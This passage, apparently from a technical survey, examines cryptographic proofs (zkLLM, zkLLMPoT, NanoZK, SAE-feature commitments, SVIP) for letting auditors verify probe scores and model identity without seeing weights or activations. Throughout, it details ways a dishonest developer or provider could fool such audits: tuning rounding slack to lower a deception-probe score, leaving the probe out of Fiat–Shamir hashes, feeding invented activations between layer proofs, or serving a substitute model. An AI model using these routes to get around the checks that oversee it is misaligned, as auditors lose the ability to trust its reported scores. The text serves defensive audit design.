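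zkLLM then splits the exponential's input into digits, with one lookup table per digit. For example, exp(−37) = exp(−30)·exp(−7), so two tables with ten rows each can replace one with a hundred. zkLLM uses five tables of 65,536 rows each instead of a single table of 2⁸⁰ rows.

Because of rounding, the shares never add up to exactly one, so the check has to accept a small range. Sun and colleagues chose the range so that the total error in the output is about 0.01, comparable to the rounding error of the 16-bit numbers that models normally use. Any c within the tolerance passes, so the proof does not determine the activation exactly. This is harmless if the developer is honest. However, Llama-2-7B with 2,048 tokens has about two million rows, each with its own c, and a dishonest developer could look for a combination that pushes a probe score below a threshold. Nobody seems to have measured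 how far a score can be moved this way. Until someone does, an auditor should distrust scores that pass only narrowly.

### Joining the steps into one proof

zkLLM proves the steps in reverse order. It starts with a claim about the output and turns each step's claim into one about that step's weights and one about its input. The claims about weights end at the commitment. The claims about inputs pass from step to step until they reach the prompt, which the auditor knows and can evaluate alone. Liang and colleagues, whose zkLLMPoT follows the same plan, describe how the auditor joins two layers: the point and the value that come out of one layer's check must be identical to those that go into the next. Without this comparison, the activation link would be open.

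Sun and colleagues describe the procedure as an interactive protocol in which the auditor supplies the random points. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, note that provers usually replace the interaction with the Fiat–Shamir transform, which derives the random points from a hash. The hash must cover the full public statement, including the probe. If it left out the probe, the developer could compute the random points first and then pick a probe that passes the last check at those points.

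The available code is less complete than the design. Xia and colleagues ran a refactored release of zkLLM's public code and report that it is still interactive. An interactive proof convinces only the auditor who chose the points, because an outside reader of the record cannot tell whether the developer and auditor agreed on them in advance and staged the exchange.

More seriously, they found that the proof still passed when they changed only the values of the weights, although the code rejected truncated inputs, corrupted activations and truncated weight files. The published protocol ties the proof to the committed weights, but this code does not, so an auditor who relied on the code as it stands would learn nothing about which weights the developer used.

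### Adding the probe

To prove a probe score at layer ℓ, the developer leaves out all later layers and the output layer, and starts the chain of claims from the score. With h as the activation at the chosen token, the first claim is

s − b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

which is one more inner product, so sumcheck applies directly.

The toy model from the beginning is small enough to work through the whole chain by hand. Its weight matrix has rows (1, 3) and (2, −1), so the input (2, 1) produces the activation (5, 3). In fixed-point form, the probe is (128, −64) with offset 26, and the score is 474.

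1. The auditor subtracts the offset, which leaves 448. The developer sends (5 − 2X)(128 − 192X), whose values at 0 and 1 are 640 and −192. They add up to 448.
2. The auditor picks the point 7, where the developer's polynomial equals 10,944. The probe is public, so the auditor can compute its factor, 128 − 192·7 = −1,216. The activation's polynomial must therefore equal −9 at 7.
3. ReLU left both values unchanged, which the developer proves by lookup. It remains to show that the weights times the input give −9 at this point. The developer sends (8 − 33X)(2 − X), whose values at 0 and 1 are 16 and −25, and these add up to −9.
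4. The auditor picks the point 4, where this polynomial equals 248. The input is public and contributes 2 − 4 = −2. The weight polynomial must therefore equal −124 at column 4 and row 7.

This is the value that the developer opened in the first example of a polynomial commitment, T(4, 7) = −124. The chain now runs from the reported score to the committed weights, and the auditor has not seen the activation or any single weight. (A real proof would also mask the polynomials and the intermediate values.)

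Now suppose the developer invents the activation (1, 3), which lowers the score from 1.85 to about −0.15. The first step still succeeds because the probe's arithmetic is correct. But the invented activation's polynomial equals 15 at the point 7, so the developer would have to prove that the committed weights give 15 there, when they give −9.

At a realistic width of 4,096, the probe takes 12 rounds. In each round the developer sends a degree-two polynomial, which takes three numbers to specify, so the probe adds 36 numbers of 32 bytes each, or slightly more than a kilobyte. It needs no lookups, because the score is public and the auditor can do the final rounding. A secret probe takes a little more work, because the developer has to open a commitment to w at the last random point, where the auditor would otherwise compute the value directly.

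Other probes fit the same scheme. If a probe averages over the tokens of a 2,048-token text, the sum also runs over positions, which adds 11 rounds. LatentAudit's distance involves a matrix, so its sum runs over two indices of 4,096 values each, which takes 24 rounds. A small transformer like the one Hollinsworth and colleagues trained as a probe would need lookups for its non-linear steps, but it would still be tiny compared with the model.

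To prove a probe readout, the developer can skip the layers after the probe. zkLLM's proving time grows in proportion to the number of layers, so a probe at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers should take about half as long to prove as a full pass. Replacing the output layer saves almost no time in itself, because that layer accounts for 0.1 to 1.5% of the proving time in the benchmarks of Liang and colleagues. Stopping early doesn't require a separate proof for each layer, although *NanoZK* (2026) splits the forward pass that way and links the pieces by commitments.

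### Scoring a finished transcript

A language model needs each token before it can compute the next, so proving generation naively takes a separate proof for every token. For probe readouts, the developer can instead run the completed text through the model in a single forward pass and prove that pass once. Activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so this pass reproduces the activations from generation, apart from rounding differences.

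Proving time also grows more slowly than text length, at least for short texts. In tests on two small models, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied proving time by about 1.8. For zkLLM, Xia and colleagues found that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens multiplied it by 1.42.

The developer can generate the proof after the model has run. Gong and colleagues describe a service that answers users at normal speed and generates proofs only for the conversations an auditor later selects. To generate these proofs, the service reruns the conversations or uses stored intermediate values. The commitment prevents the developer from changing the weights in between.

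Such a proof establishes the score of a given text, but it does not show that the model wrote the text. To verify authorship, an auditor needs a proof of the full forward pass through the output layer, which gives the probability the model assigned to each next token. If the model samples tokens at random, the developer also has to fix the random seed in advance. Many audits don't need to verify authorship, because the auditor supplies the text, including any filled-in answers of the kind Hollinsworth and colleagues use.

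### Measured cost on Llama-2-7B

Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre graphics card with 40 GB of memory, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. For Llama-2-7B, the proof took 620 seconds to generate and 2.36 seconds to check, and was 183 kB long. Proving time grew more slowly than model size. For Meta's older OPT model, it rose from 221 seconds with 1.3 billion parameters to 713 seconds with 13 billion, an increase of about 3.2 times for a model ten times as large.

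*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, which proposes a spot check that takes much less computation, reports a later zkLLM run for comparison. It lists a proving time of 388.3 seconds, a proof size of 183 kB and a verification time of 2.36 seconds. The machine had an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090 gaming card, an AMD Ryzen 9 9900X processor and 32 GB of memory. Only the proving time seems to be a new measurement. The proof size comes from the original zkLLM paper, and the verification time probably does too, since it matches the original to the hundredth of a second despite the different processor.

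The team doesn't report the sequence length for this run, so the proving time is hard to interpret. A shorter input could explain much of the improvement. If the ratio Xia and colleagues measured also held for the original run, proving 1,024 tokens would have taken about 436 seconds.

Xia and colleagues' own run was much slower. They measured 47.8 seconds for one layer at 2,048 tokens and multiplied by 32 to get about 25.5 minutes. They put this at 1.9 times the 803 seconds that Sun and colleagues report, but that figure is for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. The ratio is about 2.5 against the 620 seconds for the model size that Xia and colleagues used. They ran made-up weights on a slower variant of the A100 in a shared server, so some difference is to be expected.

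| Run on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 | Graphics card | Tokens | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original measurement, 2024 | A100 | 2,048 | 620 s |
| Comparison run, 2026 | RTX 3090 | not given | 388.3 s |
| One layer, multiplied by 32, 2026 | A100 | 2,048 | about 1,530 s |

A forward pass of this model therefore takes between 6 and 26 minutes to prove on one card. At the original speed, an audit with 300 prompts would take one card about 52 hours, or half that with a probe at the middle layer. This is practical for an occasional audit of a model of this size, but not for continuous monitoring.

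### zkLLMPoT: a score that the auditor defines

zkLLM proves a model's output, and the reward-model proofs of Liao and colleagues prove one particular grade. zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, lets the auditor decide which number the developer has to prove. This makes its relation the closest published statement to a probe readout:

v = L(f(S)).

Here f is the forward pass with the committed weights, S is a set of public token sequences that the auditor chooses, and L is any agreed function that turns the model's outputs into a single number v. The system proves how well the finished model does on the auditor's data. It proves nothing about the training process, even though its name stands for "proof of training".

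Liang and colleagues' safety score, for example, is v = Σ σ(zᵢ), where the zᵢ are the model's raw predictions for the next token and σ is a public function. Each raw prediction is a linear function of the last layer's activation, so the score is close to a probe on that layer, except that its coefficients come from the model rather than from training to detect deception.

To turn this into a probe readout, f has to stop at layer ℓ, and L becomes w·h + b at an agreed token. The auditor would have to name the layer and the token rule (for example, "the last token of the response") as well as the probe. The other steps and their order could stay the same. An auditor who needs only a verdict could use the protocol's existing acceptance band, a range within which v must lie.

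zkLLMPoT has another feature that suits probes. The developer commits to the activations of every layer as part of each proof, so a probe has a definite object to attach to. The auditor could even name a second probe later. The developer would then prove one more inner product against the committed activation and would not have to repeat the forward pass. Liang and colleagues don't discuss this use, and it has a limit, since thousands of different linear scores on one activation would reveal it.

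zkLLM reports that, on an A100 with sequences of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. On the smaller models, softmax accounts for 56 to 64% of the proving time, while the layers' ordinary matrix products take only 4 to 6 seconds, as expected given sumcheck's efficiency.

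But these totals add up the single-operation benchmarks mentioned earlier, so they cover only the operations benchmarked and are not timings of a complete proof. Liang and colleagues also interpolated between measured sizes for the non-linear operations in their comparison of model sizes. The figures can't show whether zkLLMPoT is faster than zkLLM. zkLLM took 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, but it processed four times as many tokens and therefore sixteen times as many token pairs in attention.

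zkLLM's reported proof size of 183 kB seems to have a similar problem, as it probably leaves out the commitments to intermediate values. zkLLMPoT's proofs are 17 to 20 MiB, about a hundred times as large, even though both systems use the same kind of commitment and zkLLMPoT's models and inputs are smaller. At 48 bytes per curve point, 183 kB has room for about 3,800 points, or 119 for each layer of Llama-2-7B. The attention step in each layer involves several tables with 134 million entries, and the protocol requires a commitment to each table. An auditor should therefore expect to receive megabytes, which is no obstacle in practice.

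The missing end-to-end proof matters more. Liang and colleagues count 1,926 separate sumcheck and lookup arguments in a complete proof for OPT-1.3B, and the proof's security depends on joining all of them correctly. The refactored zkLLM code shows how this can go wrong. Its separate steps ran and verified even though the values of the weights had no effect on the result.

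## Reading a middle layer: proofs joined at layer boundaries in NanoZK

A chain of sumchecks like zkLLM's can stop at the layer that a probe reads. NanoZK, a proof system for language models from March 2026, instead makes a separate proof for each layer and publishes a commitment to the activations between each layer and the next. Several machines can then prove different layers at the same time, and a probe's readout can be tied to a published commitment. Splitting the proof also gives a dishonest developer new places to cheat, because the auditor never sees the activations passed between proofs.

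### One proof per layer

In NanoZK, proof 0 covers the embedding, which turns each input token into a vector. Proofs 1 to L cover the L layers, and proof L + 1 covers the output layer. The developer runs the model once and records the activations at every layer boundary. The proofs can then be generated in parallel.

Each layer proof shows that the developer has weights that match the published commitment, along with incoming activations and the outgoing activations the layer computes from them using those weights. Something public must also force neighbouring proofs to use the same vector as one layer's output and the next layer's input.

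### Hashes and boundary commitments

In NanoZK's main description, the developer publishes a hash H(h) of the activations at each layer boundary, using the standard hash function SHA-256, but the layer circuits don't compute any hashes. Computing SHA-256 in a circuit would take about 25,000 constraints for every 64 bytes. The activations of 128 tokens at width 768 are 98,304 numbers, so at two bytes each, hashing a single boundary would add about 77 million constraints.

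The auditor can't compute the hash either, because h is secret. As with LatentAudit's trace hash, the developer can publish the hash of the toy model's true activation (5, 3) and use an invented (1, 3) in the next proof. NanoZK mixes the hashes into the Fiat–Shamir challenges, which stops anyone from attaching a finished proof to different hashes, but the developer chooses the hashes before making the proof. The hashes therefore don't join the proofs. They only prevent the developer from changing its record of the run afterward, which would help an inspector who later sees the activations.

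Appendix A of the NanoZK paper uses a different commitment, and the formal soundness theorem is about that version. If h₁ to h_N are the activations of all tokens at one boundary, the commitment is

B = h₁G₁ + h₂G₂ + … + h_N G_N + rU

where the Gs and U are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number. Remainders modulo 23 can stand in for the curve, with multiplication in place of adding points. Take 2 and 3 for the Gs and 13 for U. With r = 2, the activation (5, 3) gives

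2⁵ · 3³ · 13² = 146,016,

which leaves the remainder 12, so B = 12.

A group this small is not secure. With r = 1, the invented activation (1, 3) gives 2 · 27 · 13 = 702, which also leaves a remainder of 12. On NanoZK's curve, which has about 2²⁵⁵ points, nobody can feasibly find a second opening like this. But an opening exists for every possible activation, so B reveals nothing about h.

In this version, each layer's circuit checks that the incoming activations open one boundary commitment and the outgoing activations open the next. The proofs for layers 1 and 2 therefore both refer to the same B₁. By knowledge soundness, a developer who can make both proofs knows an opening of B₁ from each. If the two openings contained different activations, the developer would have broken the commitment's binding property. By the theorem, the chance of accepting a false proof for a 12-layer model is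 below about 10⁻³⁶.

Appendix A still uses SHA-256, but on the public commitments, so the auditor can recompute the hashes. Each hash covers the current B, the layer number and the previous hash. This chain adds little to the soundness, since the auditor already has every B, but it is convenient. The hash at layer 16 fixes every boundary up to that layer, so a developer could publish those 32 bytes before the auditor chooses a probe.

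### Getting the committed vector into the circuit

Checking that a secret vector inside a circuit opens an outside commitment can take longer than the rest of the proof. For weight commitments, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found in *Artemis* that this check can take more than 90% of the proving time for some larger models. The simple approach is to recompute the commitment inside the circuit. This is slow because curve points and circuit values usually follow different arithmetic, so the circuit has to emulate every curve operation in many small steps.

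A more efficient approach reuses commitments that the prover already makes. Halo2, the proof system behind NanoZK, arranges all values in a grid and commits to each column. The values of interest may be scattered over several columns and mixed with others, so Lycklama and colleagues add a column that holds copies of just those values in the agreed order, then compare it with the outside commitment at a random point. For VGG, an image model, this reduced the check's overhead from 11.5x to 1.1x.

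The comparison has to mask the value at the random point, or every proof would leak one equation about the committed data. An earlier system, VerITAS, reportedly leaks in this way. In NanoZK, each inner boundary is used in two layer proofs, plus one more proof for every probe that reads it, so without the mask, each new probe would leak more.

Appendix A's estimate that opening the boundaries adds hardly any work for the prover would hold only with the approach that needs less computation. In the outline, however, the circuit seems to recompute the sum of curve points. The circuit also checks the weights against a Merkle root. Since the paper rules out SHA-256 inside the circuit, the tree would need a different hash, and the timings don't include the work of computing it.

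Layers can also be joined without any commitment to the activations. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) gives each stage's output a fingerprint by treating its entries as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluating it at a random z. With z = 10, the activation (5, 3) has the fingerprint 5 + 3·10 = 35, and (1, 3) has 31. The next stage's input must have the same fingerprint. A developer who knew z in advance could substitute (15, 2), which also gives 35, so z must stay unpredictable until both vectors are fixed. Wang then merges the proofs in pairs until one short proof remains. The short proof would suit an auditor, but a later probe would have nothing to attach to at layer 16, so the developer would have to include the probe before merging.

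In *ZKSL*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) build the commitments into the proof system. They consider organisations that train a model together without trusting each other, exchanging activations instead of raw data. They also prove layers in parallel, and report up to 73% less proving time on small recommendation and image models.

### A probe at layer 16 of 32

NanoZK doesn't include probes, but its boundary commitments could support them. For a probe on the output of layer 16, the developer would send

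- proof 0 for the embedding and proofs 1 to 16 for the layers;
- the boundary commitments B₀ to B₁₆;
- a proof that the probe gives the score s on the activations in B₁₆.

That is 17 of the 34 proofs for a full pass, plus the probe.

B₁₆ covers the activations of all tokens as one long list h. To read a single token, the auditor makes a public list a of the same length, with the probe's weights w at that token's positions and zeros elsewhere. An inner-product argument can then prove the claim s − b = a·h directly for the committed list, without a circuit. For 2,048 tokens at width 4,096, the list has 2²³ entries, so the argument takes 23 rounds with two curve points each, or about 1.5 kB.

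As with zkLLMPoT's committed activations, a second probe can come later, and the same 17 proofs serve any probe at layer 16 or earlier.

All 17 proofs are needed. NanoZK lets auditors save time by checking only some layers, preferably those whose weights most affect the model's predictions. This preference doesn't help with a probe. If the auditor skips proof 9, the developer can put any activations into B₉, and the later layers will process them correctly. This works equally well whether or not the skipped layer is important. If the auditor instead picks 8 of the 16 layers at random, after the developer has published all the boundaries, a single false layer goes undetected half the time. Over five such audits with one false layer each, the probability that all five false layers go undetected is about 3%.

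"Layer 16" also needs a definition. Here it means the output of the sixteenth layer, but software that counts from zero numbers that layer 15, so a developer could prove the wrong layer by mistake. Some probes read a value inside a layer, such as the output of attention before the model adds it to the running vector. Appendix A has no commitment at that point, so the layer's circuit would have to expose an extra commitment.

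### Probes that read several tokens or layers

Suppose the toy model processes two tokens, with activations (5, 3) and (1, 2). The probe w = (0.5, −0.25) with b = 0.1 then gives 1.85 on the first token and 0.10 on the second. The reported score depends on how the probe combines these two values.

| Rule | Public list a | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (0.5, −0.25, 0, 0) | 1.85 |
| Last token | (0, 0, 0.5, −0.25) | 0.10 |
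| Average | (0.25, −0.125, 0.25, −0.125) | 0.975 |
| Highest | no single list | 1.85 |

If the alarm threshold is any score above 1, two of these rules trigger it and two don't, so the public statement has to include the rule. In the reward-model proofs of Liao and colleagues, the position of the last token is a secret input. A developer who could keep positions secret here could choose between scores of 0.10 and 1.85. In NanoZK the tokens can be public, and proof 0 takes them as its input, so the auditor can work out the positions and write the list a without help. If the prompt is secret, the developer also has to prove that it applied the position rule correctly.

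An average score over 2,048 tokens needs the same 17 proofs as a single token's score, and still only one inner product on B₁₆. The highest score takes more work, because the developer has to show that s is the score of some token and compare it with all 2,048 token scores to show that none is higher. The developer could avoid these comparisons by publishing all the token scores and proving them together with a random combination. Publishing one extra score per token reveals little about the activations.

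Some probes learn to weight each token based on the activations. Such a probe needs its own small circuit, including a softmax, and that circuit has to open B₁₆ just as a layer's circuit would.

A probe that reads six layers, like the best ones of Hollinsworth and colleagues, needs six boundary commitments, but layer proofs only up to the deepest of the six. They run the model twice, once with "Yes." filled in and once with "No.", and each run has its own boundaries. At layer 16, each run needs 16 layer proofs and one embedding proof, so one published number requires 34 proofs.

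### Sizes and times

NanoZK's proofs are about 6.9 kB per layer at width 768, or 83 kB for the 12 layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If the proof size per layer stayed the same in a larger model, the proofs for the 16 layers before the probe would total about 110 kB. The timings are less complete, because the largest width timed is different for the two parts of a layer, attention and the MLP, which transforms each token separately.

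| Part | Width | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 768 | 6.3 s, measured on a CPU |
| Attention | 256 | 184 s, measured on a CPU |
| Whole layer | 128 | 50.2 s, measured on a CPU |
| Whole layer | 768 | about 68 s, projected for a GPU |

NanoZK projects that proving all of GPT-2 would take about two minutes with one GPU per layer. This is probably far too optimistic. The proving time for a whole layer almost quadruples when the width doubles, so a layer of width 768 would take about 30 minutes on the CPU. The projection assumes that a GPU does the main operation 15 to 30 times faster, but in the paper's own test an RTX 3090 was at best about twice as fast as the 32-thread CPU, so a layer would still take around 15 minutes.

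A more basic problem with the MLP figures is that the measured circuit probably contains only part of the MLP's arithmetic. At width 768, an MLP of the usual shape has about 4.7 million weights, and the circuit has 16,384 rows, so it needs 288 columns to hold each weight once. A Halo2 proof contains at least 32 bytes per column, so the MLP proof should be at least 9.2 kB, but it is only about 3.5 kB. Proving time also rises only from 4.8 seconds at width 64 to 6.5 seconds at width 2,048, although the number of weights grows about a thousandfold.

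It's also unclear whether the timings include the boundary commitments. A breakdown of the proving time lists hashing the activations but not opening a commitment to them, so the prototype may use the weaker join. The code, which the paper says will be released with the conference proceedings, should settle both questions. Until then, NanoZK's design is more useful than its performance figures.

### Approximation errors in the activations

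NanoZK replaces functions such as the exponential with lookup tables and straight lines between the entries. In tests on GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium and TinyLlama with 128-token texts, this changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.01%.

Perplexity averages over many predictions, though, while a probe's score depends on one activation. For GPT-2, the largest error in any entry of the final activation was typically below 0.004. An error of that size can change a linear probe's score by at most 0.004 times the sum of the probe's absolute weights. With 768 weights of size 0.05, that limit is 0.15, but errors in random directions would mostly cancel and leave about 0.006. The error bound is lower at a middle layer because, in the paper's error model, each layer adds a small error and enlarges the earlier ones by 5%. The bound at layer 16 is about a third of the bound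 at layer 32.

The error could be much larger in long texts. NanoZK's table for the exponential in attention starts at −8, and the circuit treats anything lower as −8. A token that should receive almost no attention therefore still gets e⁻⁸, or 0.00034, of the strongest token's weight. In a text of 128 tokens, these excess weights add up to at most 0.04 of the strongest token's weight. With 2,048 tokens they can reach 0.69, which would reduce the share of a token that should get nearly all the attention to 0.59. The circuit would need changes for such texts anyway, because the step that finds the maximum handles at most 256 tokens. A developer who extended the circuit without also extending the table could produce a valid proof of a score that the original model would not give.

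## Committing internal features before the auditor asks: sparse-autoencoder traces

Almost all of NanoZK's computation goes into the layer proofs rather than the boundary commitments. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) keeps a commitment but replaces the proofs with a statistical test. A company that serves a model commits to features of the model's activations before an auditor asks about them. The auditor later opens a few positions and compares them with values recorded from the advertised model.

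The protocol targets fraud in which a company advertises a large model but answers with a cheaper one. An auditor of probe scores has the same problem, because the scores could come from a model other than the committed one.

### From activations to a Merkle leaf

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned encoder that represents an activation as a few active features out of many. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength, and multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results gives roughly the original activation. For example, the activation (5, 3) could be 2 times the direction (1, 0) plus 3 times the direction (1, 1), with every other feature inactive. The SAE that Liu used for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 131,072 features, of which 114 are active on average.

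At each token position t, the provider keeps the 32 strongest features and lists their identifying numbers and strengths in fₜ, with the strengths rounded to a 16-bit format. The provider hashes fₜ into leaf t of a Merkle tree and fixes the root before the auditor requests any opening. Each feature takes six bytes, so opening one position in a 1,024-token text would take about half a kilobyte, including the path of hashes.

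An auditor could also use an opened list to estimate a linear probe's score, although Liu doesn't propose this. In the toy case, both features together give the correct score of 1.85. If the list kept only the strongest feature, the reconstructed activation would be (3, 3) and the score 0.85, which is below the alarm threshold of 1. Keeping 32 features out of 114 could cause the same kind of error. (It also wouldn't work directly for Qwen3-1.7B, where the features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input.)

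### The z-score rule

The auditor compares the features with a public library of 96 reference prompts taken from published research on mechanisms in language models, such as recalling a fact or continuing a repeated pattern. Liu calls these prompts probes, but they are unrelated to linear probes.

For each prompt i, the library lists the 32 strongest features Sᵢ in the genuine model, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature's strength over repeated honest runs. The score is

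z = (1/3,072) · Σᵢ Σ_f |v(f) − μᵢ(f)| / σᵢ(f),

where f runs over the features in Sᵢ and v(f) is the committed strength, or zero if the feature is not on the committed list. There are 3,072 terms because each of the 96 prompts has 32 features. The provider passes if z is at most a threshold τ.

Suppose a reference has two features with means 2 and 3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. An honest run with strengths 2.05 and 2.9 is off by 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, so its score is the average, 0.75. A substitute with strengths 1 and 0 is off by 10 and 30 standard deviations, so it scores 20.

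Liu set τ to 1.509 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and to 1.09 for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

### How much honest runs differ

Two honest runs of the same model rarely give identical activations. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to verify inference despite such differences, attributes them to floating-point addition, whose result depends on the order of the terms. The software routine, the other requests in the batch and the hardware all affect that order. The standard deviations in the library must cover this variation, or honest providers will fail verification.

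For Gemma-2-2B, Liu first calibrated σ on eight configurations, which combined two number formats, two attention routines and two positions. Some standard deviations were close to zero, so ordinary rounding produced deviations of more than a thousand σ, and honest runs at some positions scored about 58. Recalibrating on 32 configurations fixed this and led to the threshold of 1.09.

Liu also had to raise the Qwen threshold. The first 64 honest runs used a single attention routine and scored at most 1.12, which suggested a threshold of 1.13. Liu then made 48 more runs with two attention routines and new random seeds, and half of those runs scored above 1.13. The median scores for the two routines were close, at 0.958 and 1.002, so the seeds seem to have mattered more. The new threshold is 1.509, the highest score among all 112 runs.

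None of the 112 runs exceeds this threshold, by construction. Liu gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 2.64% on the honest failure rate, but that calculation assumes that the runs are independent and the threshold was fixed in advance. The runs came in groups of four, and scores within a group had a correlation of 0.88 in the original 64 runs. If each group counts as one run, there are 28 runs and the limit rises to about 10%. Another set of seeds could also raise the maximum again, as the last set did.

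The two Gemma thresholds agree to within 0.0001 despite the difference in model size, which Liu also finds encouraging. The agreement is only weak evidence that the test would work on a much larger model, because the rule divides every deviation by its own standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of the model. For normally distributed noise, the average would be about 0.8 for any model.

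### Which text the references fit

The description of the protocol has a gap. The auditor is supposed to open random positions and score them against the library. But Liu also calculated the lowest score that any single list of 32 features could get against all 96 references, which is 44.24 for Qwen3-1.7B. The references contain 1,472 different features in total, so one list can match only a few. Liu presents this score as a barrier to forgery, because a provider who invents a list without running the model would still score at least 29 times the threshold.

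The minimum score of 44.24 against the whole library also applies to honest lists, so an honest run that scored 1.5 can't have compared one list with all 96 references. Liu probably ran the model on every reference prompt and compared each resulting list with that prompt's own reference. An auditor who opened a random position in an ordinary conversation and applied the rule literally would reject every honest provider.

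For the test to work, the auditor would have to send the reference prompts as if they were ordinary requests. The minimum of 44.24 then no longer protects against forgery, because a provider that recognises a public prompt can commit to its published means and score zero. The provider could also run the advertised model only on the reference prompts.

Keeping the prompts secret and replacing them regularly would help against both. Liu suggests this, and tested a 64/32 split of the library into public and secret prompts. A substitute optimised against the public prompts scored 54.6 on them and 57.9 on the secret ones. But a list that shares no features with the library scores 57.38, so the optimisation had achieved almost nothing that could have carried over to the secret prompts. Liu did not repeat the split with the most successful substitute.

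### SVIP and the answer it leaves open

Liu compares the protocol with *SVIP*, an earlier one by Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), who are not the Sun and Li behind zkLLM. SVIP is for customers who rent computing power to run an open model and want to check that the provider ran it. A platform that both the customer and the provider trust must set it up.

1. The platform gives the user a secret string of 48 bits and gives the provider only an encoded version of it.
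2. The provider runs the prompt through the model and feeds the last layer's activations, together with the encoded secret, into a small transformer. It returns the resulting 1,024 numbers along with the answer.
3. The user computes a target from the prompt and the secret, and a small network predicts the same target from the returned numbers. The user accepts if prediction and target are close enough.

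The platform trains these networks so that the prediction succeeds only with activations from the advertised model. The secret is essential because a provider could otherwise search directly for numbers that pass. When Sun and colleagues tested a version with no secret, this search succeeded 99.9% of the time without running any language model.

In tests with five open models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP rejected 3.0 to 4.4% of honest answers and accepted fewer than 3% of answers from smaller substitutes. Verification added less than 0.01 seconds per prompt. Sun and colleagues estimate that testing with 30 prompts reduces the chance of either error to below one in 100,000, assuming that the errors are independent and that the provider uses the same model throughout.

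According to Liu, an SVIP provider is asked for evidence after serving the answer, which lets a dishonest provider forward the question to the advertised model. In SVIP as published, however, the evidence arrives with the answer. It still doesn't bind the answer, because the returned numbers depend only on the prompt. A provider could run the prompt through the advertised model once and let a smaller model write the answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cover the prompt side and mention including the answer as future work.

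Liu reports that an SVIP-style baseline missed all 11 substitutes it was tried on, while the new protocol caught all 11. The baseline assumes that the provider sends every check to the advertised model, so the check receives genuine activations and passes no matter which substitute wrote the answer. All 11 misses follow from this assumption, so they illustrate a single weakness and don't measure how well SVIP's trained networks recognise a substitute.

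### The substitutes

The protocol rejected all 17 substitutes counted in Liu's abstract. An appendix gives the number as 33, apparently because it lists variants separately. The substitutes fall into three classes: smaller models from the same family, models from other families, and smaller models trained to imitate the advertised model's activations. The lowest score for each advertised model came from an imitator.

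| Advertised model | Threshold | Lowest score | Score divided by threshold | Rise in the imitator's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.509 | 4.19 | 2.8 | 1.55 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.09 | 105.9 | 97 | 436 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.09 | 43.7 | 40 | 30 times |

The two Gemma imitators predicted text so badly after training that no provider could have served them to customers. Most of the other substitutes were also easy to detect. On Qwen3-1.7B, models from other families scored between 52 and 81, and several entries in the full results are exactly 57.38, the score for a list with no matching features.

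The Qwen imitator is therefore the most informative case. It scored within a factor of three of the threshold and still produced usable, if worse, text. Training it took 24 minutes on one graphics card and cost about $0.32. Liu also tried larger imitators, longer training and direct optimisation against the scoring rule. None of these scored lower, but most were single runs. Where Liu repeated a run three times, the scores ranged from 4.99 to 7.80. A provider that stands to save millions could spend far more on an imitator, and Liu says the study does not cover full retraining.

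Liu is the paper's only author and promises to release the code on publication. A third version, with the same abstract, had appeared by the end of May 2026. There seems to be no independent replication, and the protocol is untested on models above 9 billion parameters. Liu says this is because nobody had released SAEs for a 70-billion-parameter model, but Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* offers one, so someone could run that test.

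### What the commitment costs and what it binds

An honest provider does little extra work. Computing the features and the commitment added 18.5% to the time of a forward pass for a single request, but only 2.1% when the provider processed 32 requests together. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that committing to the activations after every layer added 0.97% to the time of running Llama-2-13B, but states that this does not prove the full inference correct.

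The Merkle root fixes the lists but doesn't show where they came from. A provider could commit to features from a harmless prompt and attach them to the answer to a dangerous one. Including a hash of the prompt in the leaf wouldn't prevent this, for the same reason that LatentAudit's trace hash didn't connect its proof to the model's run.

The provider could also have a smaller model write the answer, then run the advertised model over the text just to produce the commitment. Every feature would be genuine, but nothing would show which model wrote the text. A proof for a finished transcript has the same limit, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes it for all fingerprints of internal states.

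Liu argues that this second deception would save the provider little time. In a test on one RTX 3090, the deception took 97% as long as honest service. But that is one measurement, with 96-token answers, and the saving could be larger elsewhere. The provider could run the finished text through the model in one pass and stop at the layer whose features it commits to, which is near the middle of the model.

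Making cheating expensive is also the wrong deterrent for a safety audit, because a developer who wants to hide a bad probe score isn't trying to save money on computing and would willingly pay twice as much to run a harmless model alongside the real one.

More openings catch more cheating but also cause more false alarms. If a tenth of the positions are false, four random openings have a 34% chance of including at least one false position. At an error rate of 1% per opening, Liu's simulation gives a false-alarm rate of 1.9% for four openings, or 19,000 false accusations in a million honest sessions.

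Outsiders also need to know that the auditor chose the positions after the provider had committed. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced fine-tuning, the auditor must base the choice on the first value that a public source of random numbers publishes after the record is sealed, so anyone can check the order. If the provider instead derived the positions by hashing its own record, it could keep altering the record until none of the false positions were selected. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves selected parts of a committed run cryptographically, reports that one such attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds in its own system.

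### Who can calibrate a secret model

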